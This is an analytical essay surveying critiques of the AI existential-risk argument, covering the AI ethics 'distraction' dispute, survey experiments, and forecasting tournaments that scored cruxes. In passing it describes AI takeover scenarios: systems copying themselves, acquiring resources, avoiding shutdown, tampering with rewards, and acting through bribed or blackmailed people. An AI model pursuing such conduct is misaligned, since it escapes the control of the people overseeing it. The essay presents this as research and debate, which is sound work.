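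Inferential distance is a poor explanation for these objections. Thorstad wrote his first version at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has close ties to effective altruism, and the paper by Southan, Ward and Semler came out of a project there. Sharadin wrote most of his as a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, which issued the one-sentence statement on extinction. They had read Bostrom closely and could state his premises better than many people who accept them. A handful of papers can't show what philosophers in general believe, especially since people who object to an argument have more reason to write a paper than people who agree with it. But these critics already knew the premises, so explaining the argument to them again would not have helped.

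## AI ethics researchers: the charge of distraction

AI ethics researchers study how AI systems already affect the people who use them, work on them or live with their decisions. Many object less to the logic of the AI risk argument than to the attention it gets. They say talk of extinction draws concern and money away from harms that AI companies are causing now. Someone could accept all six of Carlsmith's premises and still make this charge, because it concerns the argument's effects rather than its truth. But the best-known people who make the charge also reject some of the premises.

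### The pause letter and the reply

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). More than 2,000 people soon signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

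The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. The paper's title compares such a model to a parrot because the model strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions of this importance. But they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make those decisions either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce.

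Their main complaint was that the institute had ignored the harms companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" made this worse by exaggerating what the products can do, which leads people to trust systems like ChatGPT uncritically. In their view, such phrases also credit software with agency, so people blame the machine for harms that the company that built it should answer for. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever AI brings. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was a series of decisions that companies make for profit and that regulation can change.

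Gebru and colleagues have a similar view of the burden of proof to some of the people they criticise. They put the onus of making AI tools safe on the companies that build them. So does Holly Elmore, one of the experts McLean interviewed, though she has different dangers in mind.

### The Distraction Argument in numbered premises

The charge spread beyond AI ethics. Later in 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Thorstad, the philosopher who doubted the intelligence explosion, also made the charge on his blog. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) drew on sources like these to construct what they called the Distraction Argument. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause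 letter.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment, (b) technology executives dominate policy discussion while advocating self-regulation, (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and (d) political leaders focus legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
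3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues examined whether the premises are true. They asked the same three questions about each effect.

| Effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established. Money could go to both kinds of problem |
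| (b) Executives dominate | Partly. They are prominent, but academics and others take part | Probably not. Executives were already powerful, and in other industries they usually play risks down | It could |
| (c) Companies emphasise the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies, such as restricting what employees can disclose | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
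| (d) Politicians legislate for the future | Recent evidence suggests otherwise | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

For (d), they pointed out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also rejected the second premise as it stands, because giving more attention and resources to one problem does not always leave less for another. They conceded that some distraction could occur. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend its effort cleaning the training data, while one worried about existential risk might think that ineffective.

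Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the charge is largely unsupported. Their evidence does more to show that critics haven't proved distraction than to show that it hasn't happened. Citing one blog post, they report that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches and funding for ethics organisations, has held steady or grown. But interest could still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Their version of the charge also omits Gebru and colleagues' point about agency. If describing software as a mind helps a company avoid blame, it does so even when present harms get plenty of attention. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that they were not trying to reproduce any particular critic's position.

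The response to the pause letter also counts somewhat against the view that this kind of talk serves the companies. The letter asked them to stop work on their most valuable products, and Swoboda and colleagues note that no laboratory did. But a company could still benefit from the publicity while ignoring the request.

### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten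 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

Respondents then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the charge is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated bias, misinformation or job losses as less serious than the control group did.

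In Hoes and Gilardi's surveys, extinction headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first survey, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The third survey found a smaller rise, which could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. One result favoured the critics. In the second survey, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after the same correction this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The larger third survey found no such drop. In every group of that survey, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely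 to do so.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" that talk of existential risk distracts. Some people worried about extinction adopted the stronger claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

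The experiment measured what people thought right after reading a few headlines, so it can't show the effects of years of coverage. Respondents could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a foundation can't give the same money to two projects and a legislature has limited days for hearings. Gebru and colleagues were worried about power and public policy, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study how funders or legislators divide their money and time.

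Any distraction from other problems is more likely in the elite institutions that donors set out to persuade than among the wider public, so the people in those institutions may be the ones to study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging such institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that the people they supported found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government. The wider public was less moved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of them from a foundation that works on AI safety, write that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Messages about extinction are therefore unlikely to draw much public attention away from other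 problems.

### Whose harm, whose fault and how to count

Better data on funding would not end the dispute, because the two communities also start from different premises, such as whose harm is urgent. Mitchell, one of the four who replied to the letter, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". For her, someone an AI system is harming today has a claim that a hypothetical victim lacks. People in AI safety can answer that the victims of a catastrophe may be alive now. Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years, so the victims would include the artists and workers whom Gebru and colleagues had in mind.

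That answer persuades only people who think such systems are coming, so the dispute about urgency is partly a dispute about P1. Gebru and colleagues called digital minds "imaginary". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* reports that others on the political left still take this view, and cites a writer at *The Atlantic* who says large language models will never understand anything. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, and their break-ins at other organisations in the summer of 2026 make it harder to dismiss their abilities as marketing. Those gains do not weaken the claim about accountability, because making a product more powerful does not make a company less answerable for it.

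The communities also disagree about what causes AI failures. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and social systems that reproduce old inequalities. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks women below equally qualified men, and both the developer and the employer are content with that. Carlsmith would not call the software misaligned, because it does what its makers intended, and his six premises do not cover the problem, though an ethics researcher may regard it as a central case.

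Carlsmith's argument does include institutions, because P2 is the claim that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems. Swoboda and colleagues considered a related argument, that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, so people should work on those failings and need not study AI takeover. They replied that almost any technological disaster involves a human failing if one traces the decisions back far enough. To know which failings matter most, researchers may have to study how a takeover could happen.

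The third difference is how to rank problems. Gebru and colleagues blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do today. Longtermists often compare problems by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. If the future could hold a hundred trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation. By that measure, addressing documented injuries to people alive today will nearly always rank below reducing extinction risk. A critic can accept the multiplication and still distrust the method, because nobody can measure such a small probability and the future population is a guess. Gebru and colleagues noticed that a footnote in the letter gave eugenics, which has harmed people since the nineteenth century,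 as an example of something "potentially catastrophic".

The AI risk argument doesn't depend on the hundred trillion. About eight billion people are alive now, and a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation. P6 refers to humanity's long-term potential, but a speaker could replace it with a premise about living people and keep P1 to P5 unchanged. This answers the objection about the far future, but it will not satisfy someone who objects to multiplying a guessed probability by a very large number of people, living or future.

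### A community that trains, funds and cites itself

Other critics have asked how people come to hold these premises. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) contend that web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Funding helped the community grow, notably grants in 2022 from a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the community survived the exchange's bankruptcy.

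If the people who forecast AGI also write the safety papers, judge the prizes and advise the students, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. Such a community can also leave a premise unstated for years, because few members meet anyone who would ask about it. Ahmed sees practical consequences too, and in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she describes narratives about AI as political artefacts that help determine how governments fund research.

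People in AI safety accept part of this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual world outside universities, the field may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. Several of the experts McLean interviewed also found the field insular. But they disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen, so the community is less uniform than a term like "epistemic community" may suggest. How people acquired a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth, so their work cannot show whether ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and shared values, are any less insular.

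### Whether AI safety has to be about extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, were more conciliatory and questioned whether existential risk defines AI safety. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, added influential work that the databases had missed, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers. They sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk directly.

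*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, concluded that most of the AI safety research it reviewed extends ordinary safety engineering. The paper lists three drawbacks of equating AI safety with preventing extinction. Doing so may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh added in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that practical lawmakers may be wary of what sounds like science fiction. She thought a credible agenda should put measurable risks first while still considering unlikely catastrophes.

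Their method partly determined the result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in many papers on the reliability of ordinary machine learning. They acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. A safety researcher could add that the number of papers on a danger reflects how easy the danger is to study rather than how serious it is. Still, the review shows that people can do a great deal of useful safety work without accepting any of Carlsmith's premises.

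If AI safety meant any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, most ethics researchers would already be doing it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to think and talk about their field.

### Closer subjects, separate people

Two studies from 2026 give different impressions of whether the communities are converging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Both fields now study how to explain AI decisions, design trustworthy benchmarks and govern AI. The language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers over time, though the recent part of this trend may come from researchers using AI tools that make everyone's prose alike.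 Their methods still differ, in that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects and safety researchers almost never do. Even where both want explanations, ethics researchers want them so that somebody can be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure.

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics. They also report that 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields, and infer that contact depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so the divide itself accounts for little of that concentration. They labelled papers by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more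 papers had used keywords from both lists, so the boundary is less sharp than one would infer from the 83 percent figure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the communities work together on the problems they share and set aside their moral and political differences for now. Researchers could start now with benchmarks or explanations. They would still disagree about whose harm is urgent, who is at fault and how to count future people, and those disagreements matter most when there is only enough money for one project.

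Some people in AI safety have begun to worry about distraction themselves. Unions, social conservatives and environmentalists have joined a growing backlash against AI, mostly over present harms. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, writes that the safety community is split on whether the backlash could distract from the biggest risks. Those who fear it could are assuming that attention is limited, as Gebru and colleagues did in 2023.

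## Forecasters: what remained in dispute after weeks of argument

Forecasters state their beliefs as probabilities, so anyone can see how much an argument has changed their minds. They have also heard the AI risk argument at length from people who accept it, whereas Field's respondents read one short text. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought believers and doubters together and asked them to persuade each other.

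### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Some were domain experts in AI or another possible source of catastrophe. Others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of short-term forecasting. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

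The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Four months of discussion barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the result would be puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

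Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation, which was that the superforecasters may have missed the argument rather than rejected it. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered it, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was unprepared to explain to intelligent doubters why he took AI so seriously.

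### Eight weeks with the full argument

The institute's second project tested that explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In such a study, opponents must describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that both sides agree would change their minds. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

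The team recruited two groups of 11. The sceptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

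Before the debate began, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

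At the start and the end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' average also fell slightly. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate seems to have had little effect on these changes. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned in the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

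Another of the six had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover", which did not count as an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Carlsmith's P6 also covers permanent AI rule over billions of living people. A participant could therefore have accepted all six of his premises and still given a low probability of catastrophe. The groups were somewhat closer on a less demanding question, about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, with medians of 32 and 1 percent.

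### They understood each other

At the end, the team asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics summarised the case for concern well. They wrote that alignment was technically hard, that progress had been faster than predicted, that companies had incentives to be careless and that instrumental convergence might be likely. One sceptic, whom the team calls Blake, wrote from the other side's point of view and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence, a term that most of the machine learning researchers in Field's survey barely knew.

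Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the view that the groups disagreed because they had not understood each other. They acknowledge that understanding may go deeper than the ability to summarise, and some participants still felt misunderstood. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

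People who take part in adversarial collaborations often finish with much the same views they started with. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34 percent reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24 percent reported that nobody had, and 41 percent gave answers it classed as complicated. Those scholars could usually test their theories with an experiment, which forecasters cannot do for claims about the year 2100.

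### Scoring a crux

The participants couldn't wait until 2100, so they looked for cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the team turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how likely they would then think catastrophe was. The team could calculate the estimate of catastrophe after a "no" from these answers, because a person's current estimate should equal the average of their estimates after "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability of each answer.

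The team scored the questions on two measures. *Value of information* is how far a person expects the answer to move their own estimate. A question about an alarming event scores low on this measure if the person thinks the event will almost certainly not happen. *Value of discrimination* is how much closer two people can expect their estimates to be once they know the answer. Both scores use a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

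The question that did most to bring the groups' views closer together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, which was then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question or a nearly identical one was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

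The team illustrated the calculation with Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is, so the team combined their views by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315 to 0.685, or 0.460. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.176 × 0.460, which is 0.285, and odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of 22.2 percent. The gap they can expect is then:

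0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than the present gap. On their logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate a reduction of 5.35 percent, which they express as 1.22 points. So the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95 percent of this pair's disagreement unresolved.

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The question still narrows the gap on average because a no is more likely, and several more years without these abilities would reassure Yael. Blake is unusual among the sceptics. The median sceptic gave a yes only a 1 percent chance, but a yes would have raised that sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. The question is still open, though METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)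 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

The scores are low partly because sceptics can expect only small changes in their estimates, whatever the question. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or above, because the average of their future estimates would then exceed their present one. The team also asked about events one at a time, so it doesn't know how participants would react if several surprising events happened together.

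People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if, by 2030, AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they had about ten minutes to think, but 17 percent, lower than their starting point, when they had an hour for a similar question. They also often predicted that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet political attention to AI was the main reason they gave for lowering them during the project.

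### Questions that moved one side or neither

Some popular topics of debate were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate at all if economic growth in the United States averaged 4 percent a year, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in different kinds of AI model would not have changed it either. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration would not be very difficult to produce, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed one. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect the question's wording was at fault, since related questions about power-seeking worked better as cruxes. But the answers suggest that another experiment like OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would have persuaded few participants, and the sceptics wanted to see dangerous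 behaviour in the real world.

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became worried. The concerned group would learn most if three out of five named alignment researchers, one of whom was Richard Ngo, halved their estimates of the danger. The median concerned participant would then lower their own estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. One sceptic said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

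Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose judgement they trusted changed their minds, there would likely be good new evidence by then. The researchers doubt that participants were simply planning to follow their friends. Even so, each side gave much less weight to a change of mind by the other side's experts. Aristotle's point about the character of the speaker seems to apply even to people who had spent two months discussing the arguments themselves.

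### What the sides expected by default

The two groups agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. This prediction is close to P1 with a later deadline.

The two groups disagreed about how quickly the world would change afterwards. The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly and that businesses would take time to adopt the technology. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up AI research, and that a system without a robot body could act through computers or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The sceptics'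 median was 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never".

The groups also disagreed about what happens if nobody makes a special effort. Teshi, a participant from the concerned group, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success" and the concerned group's as "default-failure". The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With four steps, each with an even chance, the first method gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction and the second about a 6 percent chance of survival.

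Multiplying probabilities does not show which list of conditions to use. Carlsmith's six premises list things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so anyone who presents the argument in his form is already using the sceptics' method. This form makes the argument clear, but it may also encourage a doubtful listener to lower the estimate a little at each step.

A disagreement about the burden of proof lay behind these habits. Both groups accepted, as Thorstad does, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that disappeared after humans reached their continents, and thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside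 something more intelligent than themselves. No forecasting question could show which of these precedents was the right one to use.

The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One of them, Gus, had followed the reasoning about instrumental convergence but distrusted thought experiments in general after discussing many of them at college. A commenter on the forum thought the concerned group might rely on theory because it predicts a break with history and has to explain why that will happen, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another wondered whether concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects or might be making an exception for AI. The study didn't test this because it covered only AI.

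### The goals of machines and the later centuries

Some of the dispute was more specific and concerned P3 to P5. The sceptics argued that an AI system could have a vast range of goals and that few of them would require everyone to die. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Other sceptics expected systems that learned from human data to absorb human values, or thought that deception and violence would do an AI more harm than good. The concerned group answered that extinction could be a side effect, because a system that sought the planet's resources for some other purpose might kill people even if killing them was not its goal. The median forecast of the probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent in the concerned group and 0.02 percent among the sceptics.

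The groups' forecasts were much closer when the questions covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. At a participant's suggestion, the team asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were as follows:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
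| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is the median of a separate answer, so the columns do not add up to 100.)

The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome over a thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. The concerned group placed most of the danger in this century and thought the worst would probably be over if humanity got through it. The sceptics spread the danger over the whole millennium.

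The two groups agree less than this may suggest, because the list includes misery that people cause by misusing AI. The sceptics thought such misery slightly more likely this century than the concerned group did, so a sceptic could reach 30 percent without believing that AI systems would ever pursue goals of their own. Still, someone who says "not by 2100" may mean "later", and a speaker who takes this to mean "never" will defend the wrong premise.

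Several sceptics described themselves as concerned about AI despite their low estimates, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another believed that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. On that view, the two groups could support the same policies even though their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

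### Whose record, and whose reasons to move?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum took the outcome as evidence against the argument. If a long argument fails to move intelligent people with good predictive records anywhere near its conclusion, the commenter reasoned, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. The commenter also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, because people in AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent.

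*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a related reason to trust the superforecasters over the tournament's experts. Superforecasters who are too optimistic will make bad predictions on ordinary questions and learn from them, while experts on catastrophes who are too pessimistic may never find out. The two groups also exchanged arguments before giving their final forecasts, so the specialists had a chance to point out dangers the generalists might have missed. The paper adds that people who expected more danger from one source tended to expect more from others, even where the dangers seemed unrelated. This suggests that some of the pessimism came from a general outlook rather than knowledge of AI.

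These are reasonable suspicions, but the sceptics were not neutral either. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because their estimates were below 1 percent in a tournament where they had already heard arguments for AI risk. This excluded anyone those arguments had persuaded. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary superforecaster would respond to eight weeks of debate. Superforecasters also have a reason to defend their method, which relies on precedent and has served them well.

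The forecasters also built their records on much shorter questions. In one large forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecaster who usually bets on little change will do well over such periods, but that is weak evidence that they can spot a rare, major change. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over most of a century.

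### The forecasts meet the facts

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Four of these concerned AI's performance on difficult tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely. Superforecasters had given those results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

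The largest surprise came at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

These results count against the assumption that AI would progress slowly, which was an important part of the sceptics' case. But a sceptic could have predicted the Olympiad result exactly and still thought P3 unlikely. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so the experts did not simply have a better sense of how fast technology advances.

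Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The institute found no significant relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they had been about the long term, so these results do not show whose estimate for 2100 to trust. The institute also scored everyone in the tournament rather than the 22 people in the later debate, and most of the questions from that debate remain open until 2030.

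Superforecasters have since changed their view of how fast AI will develop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

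The superforecasters expected AGI as soon as the experts did, but this has not made them gloomier. About 70 percent of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they also gave a 70 percent probability that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62 percent. An event of that size is far from an existential catastrophe. The panel's experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so they are not equivalent to the concerned group of 2023.

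## British parliamentarians: private briefings on extinction risk

The median sceptical forecaster spent 80 hours on the AI risk argument, while a British parliamentarian is more likely to spend 45 minutes, the length of a private briefing from ControlAI. The group campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, has published two accounts of them. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the meetings up to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the record to February 2026.

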